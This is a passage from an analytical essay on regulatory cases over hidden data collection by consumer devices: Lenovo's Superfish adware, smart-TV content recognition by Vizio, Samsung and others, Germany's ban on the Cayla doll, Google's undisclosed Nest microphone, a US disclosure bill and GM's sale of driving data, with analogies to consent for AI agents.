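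In the Lenovo case, the FTC could base its deception charge on what the pop-up said. Ohlhausen thought silence could also have supported the charge, but only because the interception was so hazardous. If a function is less dangerous, a company may be legally safer saying nothing than describing it vaguely, which is a poor incentive.

No court ruled on the argument. Idaho included the unlimited pop-ups and slow websites in its complaint, but that case ended in the same round of settlements. McSweeny got part of what she wanted in the remedy, which now requires Lenovo to tell buyers about adverts and how often they will appear.

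### Permission to keep preinstalling adware

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Lenovo Over Adware* that the settlement imposed no fines and let Lenovo continue preinstalling adware. The lack of fines reflects a limit in Section 5, which gives the FTC no power to fine a company for a first violation, but the FTC chose to let the preinstallation continue.

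CyberScoop's *Lenovo settles FTC, state complaints on preinstalled invasive adware* reported Ohlhausen's answer that the disclosures would have to be clear and conspicuous: "You can't bury it in legalese." A better reply is that the order reverses the default. A buyer who closed the old pop-up got the adware, whereas under the order a buyer gets it only by agreeing to it. McSweeny believed that most people would have kept VisualDiscovery inactive if they had fully understood it. If she was right, a real consent requirement would keep the adware inactive on most computers, while people who like price comparisons could still have them.

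That reply works for adverts but not for the interception. The order does not forbid Lenovo from preinstalling software that decrypts secure traffic, and it does not require the notice to mention decryption. Software that read everything on the laptop but sent nothing out and showed no adverts would need no consent. The order's list of personal information also omits web page addresses, which VisualDiscovery sent to Superfish, though the FTC might treat them as the content of a communication.

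The order relies on the security programme to address these dangers. This is sensible, since a shopper cannot judge how software handles certificates and her consent would not make it safer. But the FTC could have required consent as well, and EPIC's criticism is strongest on this point.

Lenovo may not have wanted to use its permission much. It said it had limited the software it preinstalled after the incident and introduced security and privacy reviews, according to ITPro's *Lenovo banned from installing bloatware on its laptops after Superfish*. The order did not restrict other manufacturers. When a member of the public asked the FTC to investigate all the software that comes with new computers, the agency replied that it would consider the request carefully (FTC, 2017).

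### Who answers for someone else's code

Komodia supplied the interception tool, Superfish built it into VisualDiscovery, and Lenovo put VisualDiscovery on its laptops. The FTC filed its complaint against Lenovo alone. It alleged that Lenovo could have discovered VisualDiscovery's flaws with "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures", while buyers had no way to learn of them. It did not allege that Lenovo knew about the shared password.

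Lawyers at WSGR concluded that the FTC expects hardware makers to evaluate the security of third-party software they preinstall. That is a fair account of the agency's position, but the facts were unusually bad for Lenovo. It had asked for the changes that led to the Komodia tool, approved the tool despite a warning, and kept shipping the original version after a researcher reported problems. A manufacturer that installed a standard component from a reputable supplier and received no warning could argue that it had taken reasonable measures, which would make the third charge much harder to prove.

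The order bars Lenovo from preinstalling software like Superfish's unless Lenovo or the supplier gives users the notice and asks for their consent. If a supplier promised to ask and then didn't, the contract alone would not excuse Lenovo, which could have to pay up to $40,654 per violation at the 2017 rate. A company that builds another firm's browser tool into its AI agent is in a similar position, because it chooses the tool and can ask what the tool reads before any user depends on it.

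## Smart televisions that recorded what was watched: Vizio, Samsung and LG

Lenovo installed its adware before selling its laptops, but the television maker Vizio also added tracking software to sets people already owned, over the internet, starting in February 2014. The FTC and the state of New Jersey sued Vizio, and in 2017 it accepted an order that requires it to ask viewers before tracking what they watch. In December 2025 Texas sued five other manufacturers over the same technology.

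### How a television recognises a film

Automatic content recognition (ACR) works much like Shazam, the phone app that names a song from a few seconds of sound. Suppose a family borrows a library DVD about living with diabetes. Their DVD player isn't connected to the internet, but their television is.

The television first samples what is on the screen. Vizio's software captured a selection of pixels, second by second. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) cites company documents that put the capture rate at once every 500 milliseconds for Samsung and once every 10 milliseconds for LG. Many sets then turn the samples into a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture or sound. When the researchers recorded network traffic, the LG set contacted its ACR server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set every minute, so the sets probably send fingerprints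 in batches.

A server compares what it receives with a library of known films, programmes and adverts. The company learns from a match which DVD the family is watching and when. The company also knows which television sent the data, because each set has its own identifier and internet address.

That address lets the company link the DVD to other information. Vizio passed the addresses to a data aggregator, which matched each one to a household and supplied details such as age, income, marital status and home value. An advertiser could then send adverts for glucose monitors to the family's phones.

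Because ACR reads the screen, it can track what people view on connected devices made by other companies. Anselmi and colleagues found some of the heaviest ACR traffic when they plugged in a laptop or games console and used the television only as a display. They found none when they watched Netflix or YouTube through the television's own apps, and suggested that copyright or agreements with the streaming companies might explain the difference.

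### What Vizio told its customers

Vizio had sold more than 11 million internet-connected televisions since 2010, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017). It turned on automatic content recognition (ACR) by default and stored the results indefinitely. It licensed each television's viewing history to companies that measured audiences or checked whether an advert had led someone to visit a website. From March 2016, it also licensed the histories to companies that used them to target adverts at particular people on their other devices.

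When the tracking software was installed on the older sets, owners saw a pop-up stating that the privacy policy had changed and that "Smart Interactivity has been enabled on your TV, but you may disable it". The pop-up gave a web address for details but had no direct link to the settings, and it disappeared after a minute. People who bought new sets from August 2014, with the software already running, saw no on-screen notice.

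In the settings menu, Vizio wrote that its "Smart Interactivity" feature "[e]nables program offers and suggestions". It did not mention viewing data there, and for more than two years it had not provided any offers or suggestions on most of its televisions. In March 2016, while the investigations were under way, Vizio sent a second pop-up that mentioned viewing data for the first time. The pop-up disappeared after 30 seconds, regardless of who was in the room.

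The FTC and New Jersey made two deception charges about this setting. The first was that Vizio had described the suggestions but left out the tracking, a half-truth like Sears's "online browsing". The second was that the suggestions did not exist. The plaintiffs also charged that the tracking itself was unfair, whatever Vizio had written about it.

When Vizio settled, its general counsel, Jerry Huang, said that the company had never paired viewing data with names or contact details, and that the FTC had not alleged otherwise. He was right, and Vizio's contracts also forbade its customers to identify people by name, but an advertiser that can reach a household's phones has little need for a name. Huang also said that the dispute concerned only the use of data in aggregate to produce summary reports. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which describes reports in which each line covers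 a single television. Vizio itself had told investors that its programme "provides highly specific viewing behavior data on a massive scale".

The owners of the older sets had the strongest grievance because they had already paid when Vizio added the tracking, like the buyers of the hypothetical lamp that gained a recording function by update. They could have switched the tracking off only if they had guessed what "Smart Interactivity" meant. The FTC did not bring a separate charge over the remote installation, so the case doesn't settle whether a company may lawfully add a function after sale if it explains it properly.

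### What the order requires

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017), Vizio must make a prominent disclosure before it collects any viewing data, apart from the privacy policy and terms of use. The disclosure must cover:

- the types of viewing data Vizio will collect and use;
- the types it will share;
- who will receive them, by name or by specific category;
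- every purpose for which Vizio shares them.

Vizio must then get affirmative express consent and explain how to withdraw it. This notice is more informative than the one required by the Sears order, which did not make Sears identify the recipients even by category.

The order also requires Vizio to ask for consent again whenever it makes a material change to anything in the disclosure. A notice that comes with a software update must be "unavoidable". A pop-up that times out would no longer be enough, because a viewer who was out of the room would not have seen it or agreed to anything.

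This is a useful model for AI agents because the duty to ask again depends on what happens to the data, not on whether the user installs something. If the dentist's patient had agreed to let an agent read her calendar, the provider would need new consent to capture her screen, which is a new type of data, but not to read the calendar faster. However, the order doesn't define "material", and a provider that changes its agent every week would have a strong incentive to interpret the word narrowly. The order also doesn't say who "the consumer" is in a household of four, so the person holding the remote control can agree for everyone.

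Vizio had 120 days to destroy the viewing data it had collected before March 1, 2016, unless the viewer had given proper consent. The cut-off is generous to Vizio because it could keep the data it collected afterwards, even though the FTC had criticised the second pop-up, shown that month, as short and hard to act on. The order also did not expressly require Vizio to recall the data it had already sold, as a reader of the FTC's business blog complained.

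An outside professional approved by the FTC must assess Vizio's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. As in the Lenovo case, the FTC automatically receives only the first assessment. The assessor must describe the privacy controls and certify that they work, but the order does not expressly require anyone to record what a television transmits.

Vizio agreed to pay $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey, which suspended $300,000 of its share. The remaining $2.2 million came to 20 cents for each of the 11 million televisions. The owners received none of it. When some objected on the blog, an FTC employee replied that individual cheques would have been too small to justify the cost of printing and posting them, so the agency's share went to the US Treasury.

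The FTC's share would be harder to get today because the agency sued under Section 13(b), which it can no longer use to obtain money after the *AMG* decision. New Jersey's share was mostly civil penalties under the state's own consumer fraud law, which the decision did not affect.

Vizio neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order records only that the complaint charged Vizio with unfair and deceptive conduct, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) wrote that the order "found" such conduct.

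### Whether viewing habits are sensitive

All three FTC commissioners voted for the case, but Ohlhausen had doubts about the unfairness charge. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, fully supported the charge that Vizio had deceptively failed to disclose its tracking. There was evidence that people do not expect a television to report what they watch, and those who know that it does might buy another model or change the settings.

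This seems more protective of consumers than her narrow view of deceptive silence in the Lenovo case seven months later. The two are compatible, because Vizio had described "Smart Interactivity" in one line of a settings menu and so had told a half-truth. Without that line, Vizio's silence might not have been deceptive under her later test.

The unfairness charge rested instead on the claim that a household's viewing is sensitive information, and that sharing it without consent causes substantial injury. Ohlhausen pointed out that the FTC had never alleged this in a complaint. The agency's established list of sensitive information covered finances, health, Social Security numbers, children and precise location.

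There is a good case for treating television viewing as sensitive. A year of viewing can suggest a family's religion, politics or illnesses, and Congress already restricts what cable companies may do with such records. It would be odd to protect viewers from the company that supplies a channel but not from the company that made the screen. Ohlhausen accepted that there might be good policy reasons to treat viewing as sensitive, but she objected that Section 5 requires the FTC to show injury and does not let it base an unfairness case mainly on public policy.

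She was probably right about the law. The complaint asserts substantial injury in a single sentence and does not describe anyone who lost money or was otherwise harmed. The FTC might have relied on the idea that a small harm to millions of people adds up, but Vizio settled, so the agency never had to defend that argument. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to study her statement for clues to future enforcement, particularly on what counts as sensitive information and how much harm matters.

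The information that many AI agents record would be easier to classify as sensitive. An agent that captures the screen every few seconds will eventually record a bank balance or a medical test result, and a note about gum disease is clearly health information. The FTC already listed financial and health information as sensitive before Vizio. The agency would still have to prove injury, so the gap that Ohlhausen identified would remain, but it would not have to argue that the information was sensitive.

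### Texas sues five manufacturers

On December 15, 2025, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL in state courts. He called their televisions "a mass surveillance system sitting in millions of American living rooms", as MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy* reported. Paxton alleged under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act that the companies recorded viewing without informed consent and sold the data for advertising. He gave them 30 days to stop or face further claims under a Texas data law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025).

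Part of the complaint against Sony may be overstated. Texas alleged that Sony monitors what people watch "across streaming apps" as well as on cable and games consoles. Anselmi and colleagues had found no ACR traffic from Netflix or YouTube on Samsung and LG sets, though they did not test Sony.

Unlike Vizio's customers in 2014, many buyers in the Texas cases had seen some kind of agreement during setup, so the dispute was largely about how hard the agreement was to understand and refuse. In Samsung's case, Texas alleged that a customer needed more than 200 clicks to get through all the privacy disclosures. Somebody who already knew the name of the right setting could have switched ACR off much faster than that, but few people would know it.

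The first rulings differed. Within days, Texas obtained a temporary restraining order that stopped Hisense from collecting or using Texans' ACR data. The law firm Willkie (2025) reported that the order was the first of its kind. On December 19, judges in two other cases refused similar orders against LG and TCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025). On January 5, 2026, a Texas court issued an order against Samsung, then set it aside the next day. Such temporary orders preserve the situation until a fuller hearing and do not decide whether ACR is lawful.

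Samsung settled on February 26. It agreed to stop collecting ACR data without Texans' express consent and to promptly update its televisions with new disclosures and consent screens, according to Zuberi's *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection* (2026). Texas abandoned its claims against LG on December 23, four days after losing its request for a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025). LG still reached an agreement with the state on May 11, 2026, but because Texas had already dropped its suit, the agreement is poor evidence that the state would have won.

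The suits against Sony, Hisense and TCL still appear to be pending in December 2026. The most recent report of their status is from July, when *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (O'Keeffe, 2026) described the cases against other manufacturers as ongoing.

A second state, Nebraska, sued TCL on November 25, 2026, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). Nebraska alleges that a TCL set disconnected from the internet stores what it has recorded and sends it once the connection returns. If Nebraska can prove this, it would be a separate hidden function, since many people disconnect a television to stop it from sending data about them. The state also relies heavily on TCL's alleged ties to the Chinese government, an argument that would not apply to most other manufacturers.

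Lawsuits by viewers have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims in a proposed class action against Sony, finding that the plaintiffs had not pleaded them adequately, but let two common-law claims proceed (Law360, *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*).

### Saying no to a television

Samsung's 2026 agreement and Vizio's 2017 order both require the company to explain ACR and get specific consent. The Vizio order also specifies what the notice must contain and requires data deletion and outside assessments, neither of which appears among the Samsung terms that Zuberi reported. Samsung's obligations cover only Texans. Both measures work only if refusing is easy and has an effect, which O'Keeffe tested for the review site RTINGS on televisions from the major brands.

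He found that Samsung called ACR "Viewing Information Services", Sony called it "Samba Interactive TV" and TCL called it "Interactive Service", which is close to Vizio's "Smart Interactivity". In its 2017 advice on the Vizio case, the FTC had warned companies that they could hardly claim to offer a choice if they hid it behind "plain-vanilla descriptors".

Some of the screens were more misleading than their names. On a Roku set, O'Keeffe first saw ACR mentioned in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the voice remote, where he had to press "I understand" to continue. A buyer would reasonably think she was agreeing to use of the microphone. A Hisense set offered ACR as an enhanced picture mode and explained how the picture would improve, but did not make clear what else might happen to the data. TCL's control appeared only after setup, although TCL had told The Verge that users decide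 during setup, according to *智慧電視的自動內容辨識與廠商對 17 個問題的回答* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of The Verge's reporting.

Vizio now asks for consent, but owners of the model O'Keeffe tested had to accept the sharing of "Activity Data" to use its apps. If they refused, they could use the television only as a screen for an aerial or other devices. If they agreed and later changed their minds, they had to reset the whole television. This may well comply with the 2017 order, which requires instructions for withdrawing consent but does not require withdrawal to be easy or forbid Vizio from making its apps conditional on consent.

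Vizio has some grounds for withholding features from customers who refuse tracking. O'Keeffe notes that before Walmart bought the company, it had a negative gross profit on devices and made its money from advertising and services. Someone who refuses the tracking and keeps the apps gets a television subsidised by other viewers' data. But that argument supports a price difference that buyers can see in the shop. Vizio's customers discover the trade only after they have unpacked the set at home, when refusing means losing features they thought they had bought. An agent's users would be in the same position if its provider advertised a memory and revealed only at first use that it came with a licence to sell what the agent remembered.

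Even opting out may not stop a television from sending ACR data. Anselmi and colleagues found in 2024 that it ended the ACR traffic from Samsung and LG sets, and O'Keeffe found the same for newer models from both companies. *Watching the Watchers* (2026) was a larger study, with 5,943 automated experiments on 12 televisions. Most of the sets stopped sending ACR traffic after the opt-out, but those from Samsung, Roku and Vizio kept sending traffic consistent with ACR, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), the English version of the digest.

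Different methods may explain the conflict over Samsung. Anselmi and colleagues looked only at servers with "acr" in their names, while the 2026 researchers played controlled material and looked for servers that responded to it. The second method could find servers with less obvious names, but it could also pick up servers that do something other than content recognition. The researchers could not read the traffic because nearly all of it was encrypted.

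According to the Chinese digest, the Vizio set's traffic did not change after the opt-out. Vizio denied that the traffic was ACR data and described it as routine diagnostic and performance information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The FTC is better placed because it can demand Vizio's latest privacy assessment and receive it within ten days, but the assessment may not settle the question if the assessor reviewed only policies and controls. Much of an AI agent's processing takes place on the provider's servers, so outside researchers would often have even less traffic to examine.

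### Why one order did not change the industry

Vizio's competitors already had ACR when the FTC sued Vizio in 2017, and they kept it afterward. Samsung adopted it in 2012, LG and Sony in 2013 and Roku in 2014, according to Anselmi and colleagues. The order bound Vizio and its successors, and the FTC could offer other companies only the advice on its blog.

The advice may have had some effect. Vizio's new customers in 2014 got no on-screen notice, whereas by 2026 Samsung, LG and Amazon were telling The Verge that their ACR was off by default. But O'Keeffe tested Amazon's Fire TV and found related data settings switched on by default. Nobody can separate the influence of the Vizio order from that of the Texas suits or of privacy laws elsewhere. Still, it is some progress that complaints are now about inadequate requests for consent rather than the lack of any request.

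It took more than eight years, partly because of the economics. A company that collects viewing data can sell its televisions for less, which is how Nebraska alleges TCL undercut its competitors. A company that honestly asks viewers for permission will lose some of the income from that data and may have to charge more. An order against one manufacturer puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on as before, as Sears complained about its own order. The payment of 20 cents a set was too small to give rivals much reason to fear a similar order.

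Providers of AI agents would face the same incentives. If the FTC obtained an order against one provider for undisclosed screen captures, the others could continue the practice, and their agents might perform better or cost less as a result.

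## Concealed microphones: the Cayla doll and Google's Nest Secure

Regulators acted against the television makers for collecting data. German law lets the authorities act against an everyday object that could record people unnoticed, even if no one has used it that way. In February 2017 they used this power to ban the talking doll My Friend Cayla. Two years later, Google's customers learned that the Nest Secure alarm contained a microphone, which Google said had never been on. No American law dealt specifically with such a component.

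### How Cayla passed on what it heard

A child could ask Cayla how tall giraffes grow and get a spoken answer. The doll picked up the question through its microphone and sent it over Bluetooth to an app on a parent's phone or tablet. The app sent it over the internet to a server, and the answer came back through the app to the doll's speaker. The manufacturer promised that Cayla had "millions of things to say", according to *Is the doll “My Friend Cayla” an illegal eavesdropping device?*, a note by the German law firm Spirit Legal.

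Parents could work out that the doll had a microphone, because it answered questions. They were much less likely to realise that strangers could use it too. A law student at Saarland University found that any Bluetooth device within ten metres could potentially connect to Cayla, even through a wall, and use both the microphone and the speaker. A neighbour could listen to a child in her bedroom and talk to her through the doll. An app could also turn off the light that showed when Cayla was recording, according to another law firm's note, CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*

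### What the German ban required

The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's telecommunications regulator, announced the ban on February 17, 2017. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, a provision against spying equipment. A device was illegal if it:

- could transmit what it picked up;
- looked like something else, or hid a microphone or camera in an everyday object;
- was particularly suited, because of its disguise or the way it worked, to recording people's private speech or images without their noticing.

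The regulator did not have to prove that anyone had misused the doll. It warned that a company could use Cayla to record children's conversations or advertise to them, and that someone nearby could listen in, but it did not allege that any of this had happened. Under Section 5, the FTC would have had to show a misleading statement or omission, or a likely injury. A clear warning on Cayla's box might not have made the doll legal in Germany, because the ban protects the people a device records, including a visiting friend who would not see the box.

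The law also forbade owning such a device, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, so families who had bought a Cayla in good faith now owned it illegally. Spirit Legal reported that the Bundesnetzagentur called on parents to destroy the doll and provided a form to confirm they had done so. The agency said it planned no proceedings against parents and would not ask shops for their names, but it left any criminal charges to prosecutors. Parents had some reason to worry about being charged. About a decade earlier, a home shopping channel had recalled a teddy bear with a built-in camera and microphone, sold as a baby monitor, and prosecutors investigated the roughly 10% of buyers who did not send it back.

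CMS questioned whether the law went this far. Section 90 covered devices "suited and intended" for secret recording, and CMS quoted wording from a 2012 amendment that limited the ban to devices with no other recognisable purpose. Cayla plainly had another purpose, so the manufacturer had a respectable defence under the wording of the time. When the regulator summarised section 90 in its announcement, it mentioned suitability but left out intention, and CMS concluded that the regulator treated the "mere possibility" of secret recording as enough.

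That defence is weaker today. The ban is now in section 8 of the TDDDG, Germany's act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services. It still covers only devices that are both suited to and intended for secret recording. But under paragraph 2, a device counts as intended for secret recording if its recording function is "not clearly recognisable to the affected person during the intended use" (English translation in DATUREX's *Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*). So an innocent motive is little help to a manufacturer if the person being recorded cannot tell that the device is recording.

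### Smartwatches and camera glasses

Within a year of the Cayla decision, the Bundesnetzagentur also banned children's smartwatches with a listening function. Parents could use an app to turn on the watch's microphone remotely, and the regulator found that some had listened in on school lessons. These parents knew about the function, but the teachers and other children did not, and a notice to the buyer would not have helped them.

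The regulator has since applied the same reasoning to robot vacuum cleaners, tissue boxes and fragrance dispensers. The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) reported that internet platforms removed more than 4,600 banned products at its request in 2021, up from 2,170 the year before.

A ban this broad needs exceptions, and the regulator has had to decide case by case what people can be expected to notice. According to CMS, the regulator usually does not act against drones because everyone knows they carry cameras. It accepts voice assistants if owners can control the recording, recognise when it is happening, and find out when and why a recording goes to the manufacturer or another company. It considers a glowing light insufficient warning on toy cars with cameras.

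The regulator decided that a light is enough for Meta's camera glasses, which look almost exactly like ordinary Ray-Bans. The small white light is the only sign that they are recording. After inspecting several models, the regulator found that a bystander could clearly tell that the glasses were recording from up to five metres away (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). It did not release its documentation. Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a first-generation pair and found the light only partly perceptible (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

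The regulator's position seems inconsistent with its view of toy cars. People are probably less suspicious of glasses than of a toy car driving up to them, so the glasses seem to need the stronger warning. Koever (2026) reports in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?* that users have also shared instructions online for covering the light or switching it off. HateAid, a group that advises victims of digital abuse, filed a criminal complaint in August 2026 against Meta and several companies that make or sell the glasses, hoping for a ruling on the question.

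The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, doesn't want the legality of smart glasses to depend on their recording light. In November 2026 it asked for the law to cover any device technically capable of recording unnoticed, with an exception for people who use the glasses as a visual aid. Koever (2026), in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses*, points out that this would probably outlaw many popular models. In the other chamber, the Bundestag, members from the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens want to make secret filming harder but oppose a ban on the glasses, according to *Rufe nach strengeren Regeln für Smart Glasses* (2026).

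### The microphone missing from the specifications

Google offered its voice assistant to Nest Secure owners in early February 2019, but it admitted a mistake only on February 19, after Business Insider asked about the microphone. *Google Admits ‘Error’ After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users* (Meyer, 2019) reported that the company said the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and that leaving it out of the specifications was an error. Google added that the microphone had never been on and would work only if a user enabled it. The company had installed it for future features, such as detecting the sound of breaking glass.

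This explanation is plausible, because a company that wanted to eavesdrop would hardly have sent its customers an announcement that revealed the microphone. But owners had to take Google's word that the microphone had stayed off. The explanation also shows that Google had plans for the microphone when it built the alarm, so somebody there knew about it long before the customers did.

Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, John Thune and Jerry Moran, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask when Google learned of the problem, what it had done to inform buyers, how it draws up its specifications, and whether any third party had used the microphone without authorisation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Leaders Seek Answers on Google Nest Undisclosed Microphones*).

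EPIC, the privacy group that had objected to the Lenovo settlement, asked the FTC to make Google sell Nest and give up the data it had "wrongfully obtained" from Nest's customers, according to *Nest’s Hidden Microphone Prompts Privacy Group to Call for FTC Action* (Newcomb, 2019).

EPIC had opposed Google's purchase of Nest since 2014, and a forced sale is a better remedy for that complaint than for the omission of a microphone from the specifications. If the microphone had never been on, there were no recordings from it to give up. The FTC did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It is unclear whether the agency ever investigated, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential.

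A deception case would have been difficult but not hopeless. A parts list suggests that it is complete, so the FTC could have called specifications that omitted the microphone a half-truth. That gives the FTC more to work with than the bedside lamp, whose maker says nothing. An unfairness case would probably have failed, because a microphone that stays off injures nobody. The FTC could have pointed to the risk that a hacker would switch it on, but it would have needed evidence that the risk was significant.

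### Whether a dormant function needs disclosing

Google could argue that it had done what the Sears and Vizio orders demand. Those orders require consent before a company collects data, and by Google's account the microphone collected nothing until the owner turned it on. On this view, a company can wait to tell people about a dormant function until they are about to use it.

By then, the owner has already bought the alarm. Someone who wanted no microphones at home could have chosen another model before buying, but afterwards she can only leave the microphone off and trust Google, or get rid of the alarm. Whether it stays off also depends on software that Google can update and an intruder might break into. These are good reasons to mention a microphone before the sale, but they are much weaker for a dormant part that could not observe anyone, such as a spare memory chip.

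A permission the user has already granted is often an AI agent's closest equivalent to a dormant microphone. The dentist's patient may have connected her email account so that the agent could find one appointment. If the same permission lets the agent read ten years of messages and send new ones, her account has a dormant function, even if the agent has only ever opened the dentist's email. Asking her again before the agent first sends a message would help, but she could have chosen better if she had known everything the permission allowed when she granted it.

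### Banning a capability or waiting for its misuse

The best argument for a ban is that secret recording leaves little evidence. A family would probably never find out that a neighbour had listened through Cayla, so a regulator that needed proof of misuse might never act. A ban also protects people who had no say in the purchase, such as the child's friends or the teacher whose lesson a parent overheard.

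But the microphone that worried Nest's customers could also have been useful, by alerting them when someone broke a window. Taken literally, a ban on everything that can record unnoticed would cover phones and laptops, and the German regulator avoids that result only by making fine distinctions about lights and drones. It is also harsh to criminalize parents who bought a doll in an ordinary shop.

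Acting against misleading descriptions is gentler, because the product can stay on sale. Germany's federation of consumer organisations is trying this with the camera glasses. It has sued Luxottica, which makes Ray-Bans, and is also taking action against Meta, with complaints about advertising, data protection and the recording light, according to Retail-News' *Smart Glasses* (2026). Better advertising would help people considering the glasses, but not the women whom strangers have filmed with them on beaches and outside bars.

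A ban makes most sense where a device, such as Cayla or the listening watches, endangers people who did not choose it and cannot detect it. Where the risk falls mainly on the buyer, as with the Nest alarm, telling her about the microphone before she pays is usually enough.

An agent can create both kinds of risk. Its screen captures mostly expose the user, who can refuse them if the provider explains them properly. But if the agent phones a dentist's surgery and keeps a recording, the receptionist needs to know, and he can't see a notice on the user's screen. Section 8 would probably not apply to an agent on an ordinary laptop, since neither the agent nor the laptop is disguised as something else. It still suggests a useful test, which is whether the person on the other end can tell that the agent is recording.

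### The Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act*, would allow unexpected microphones but require manufacturers to disclose, "clearly and conspicuously and prior to purchase", whether a covered device contains a camera or microphone. The duty depends on whether the part is present, so it would cover a microphone that is switched off.

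The bill covers consumer products that can connect to the internet. It exempts phones, laptops, tablets, products marketed as cameras or microphones, and any other device that a consumer "would reasonably expect" to have a camera or microphone. Russ Fulcher, who sponsored the House version, said in the debate that "our stoves or refrigerators shouldn't be secretly recording conversations in our homes", according to the Congressional Record.

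This test answers Ohlhausen's objection in the Lenovo case that a product has too many details to disclose them all, because manufacturers would have to mention only one kind of part, and only where it would surprise people. But if most refrigerators had microphones, buyers would come to expect them, and manufacturers could stop mentioning them. Google might have argued that people expected an alarm to listen for breaking glass, though the reaction in 2019 suggests that they did not.

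The bill would also have missed several of the products in the earlier cases. A doll that answers questions obviously has a microphone, so Cayla would probably have been exempt, and the disclosure would not have mentioned the open Bluetooth link anyway. Vizio tracked viewing through the picture on the screen, without a camera or microphone. The bill does not cover what happens to recordings, which was the issue with Amazon's Alexa.

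For agents, the exemption for laptops and phones is the biggest gap. People expect a laptop to have a microphone, but they may not expect an agent to listen through it. Adapting the test to agents would require determining what people expect the agent to do with the microphone, which is harder than determining whether there is one.

The bill does improve on Section 5 by letting the FTC seek a civil penalty for a first breach, which would count as a violation of an FTC rule. Compliance should be cheap. Industry sources told the Congressional Budget Office that most manufacturers already disclose cameras and microphones on the packaging or in advertising, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025). The office expected the FTC to need only three or four employees for the work.

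The law would not cover devices already in people's homes. The FTC would have 180 days to publish guidance, and the duty would apply only to devices made more than 180 days after that.

Congress has come close to passing the bill more than once. The House approved an earlier version by 406 votes to 12 in February 2023. An undated Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Smart Devices, Appliances with Hidden Microphones, Cameras Must Be Disclosed to Consumers*, said that a version attached to a defence bill was on its way to the president. But the committee's 2025 report mentions no such law and recommends passing a new bill that would impose the same duty.

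The House passed the current version in April 2025 with 415 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025). It and its Senate counterpart went onto the Senate's calendar the same month, and neither appears to have become law by December 2026. Both will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

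## Driving data sold to insurers' suppliers: General Motors and OnStar

General Motors (GM) customers knew that their cars could report their location, because OnStar, GM's connected-car service, used it to send help after a crash. A label about sensors would therefore not have helped them much. The FTC alleged that GM also sold records of how and where they drove, including to companies that supply car insurers. This was a secondary use, meaning a use of data for a purpose other than the one the user supplied it for. The FTC's case was about missing consent. California also argued that GM had kept and sold data without good reason.

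### From the brake pedal to the premium

GM collected the data with small programs that started when the ignition came on. The FTC's complaint describes two of them, and GM neither admitted nor denied the FTC's account.

One program belonged to Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that gave people feedback on their driving. It recorded when a driver braked or accelerated hard or went faster than 80 miles per hour, and whether she wore a seat belt. Each record included the time, the location and the car's identification number. When the driver switched off the engine, the car sent the records to GM, which passed some of them on after every trip.

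Two of the buyers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, are consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for businesses such as insurers. GM agreed to supply Verisk in December 2016 and LexisNexis in August 2019. The agencies used the identification number to match the records to a person, and their reports typically covered six months of driving. LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time.

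GM's enrolment screen explained that the car counted hard braking "regardless of the cause of the rapid speed change". If a driver braked hard because a child had run into the road, her insurer could buy a report at renewal that showed the braking but not the reason, and then raise her premium or refuse to cover her. Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer notified them that something in one had counted against them. Volvoikar (2026) describes a driver, Temeika Clay, whose premium rose by 80 percent after GM shared 603 records of her driving. The records may well have contributed, but insurers raise premiums for many reasons, and the timing alone does not show how much of the increase came from GM's data.

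The other program tracked location. From at least 2018, it recorded a car's position every three seconds, and GM's contracts called for coordinates precise to about 11 centimetres. GM eventually ran it on about nine million cars. GM licensed the data to Wejo, a British company, and then, after Wejo went bankrupt, to Jacobs, a Texas consultancy. The two companies licensed it to others, with GM's approval, for planning roads, choosing sites for shops and analysing outdoor advertising. At one point Wejo's customers could also learn which radio station was playing. The FTC could use one car's data to follow the driver circling a hospital's parking garage.

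Press accounts tend to merge the two programs. Volvoikar, for example, writes that GM collected details every three seconds and sold them to LexisNexis and Verisk. According to the complaint, the three-second tracking data went to Wejo and Jacobs, while LexisNexis and Verisk received the Smart Driver records. Those records could cost a driver money, whereas the constant tracking mostly exposed a driver's movements, and that exposure is harder to count as an injury under Section 5.

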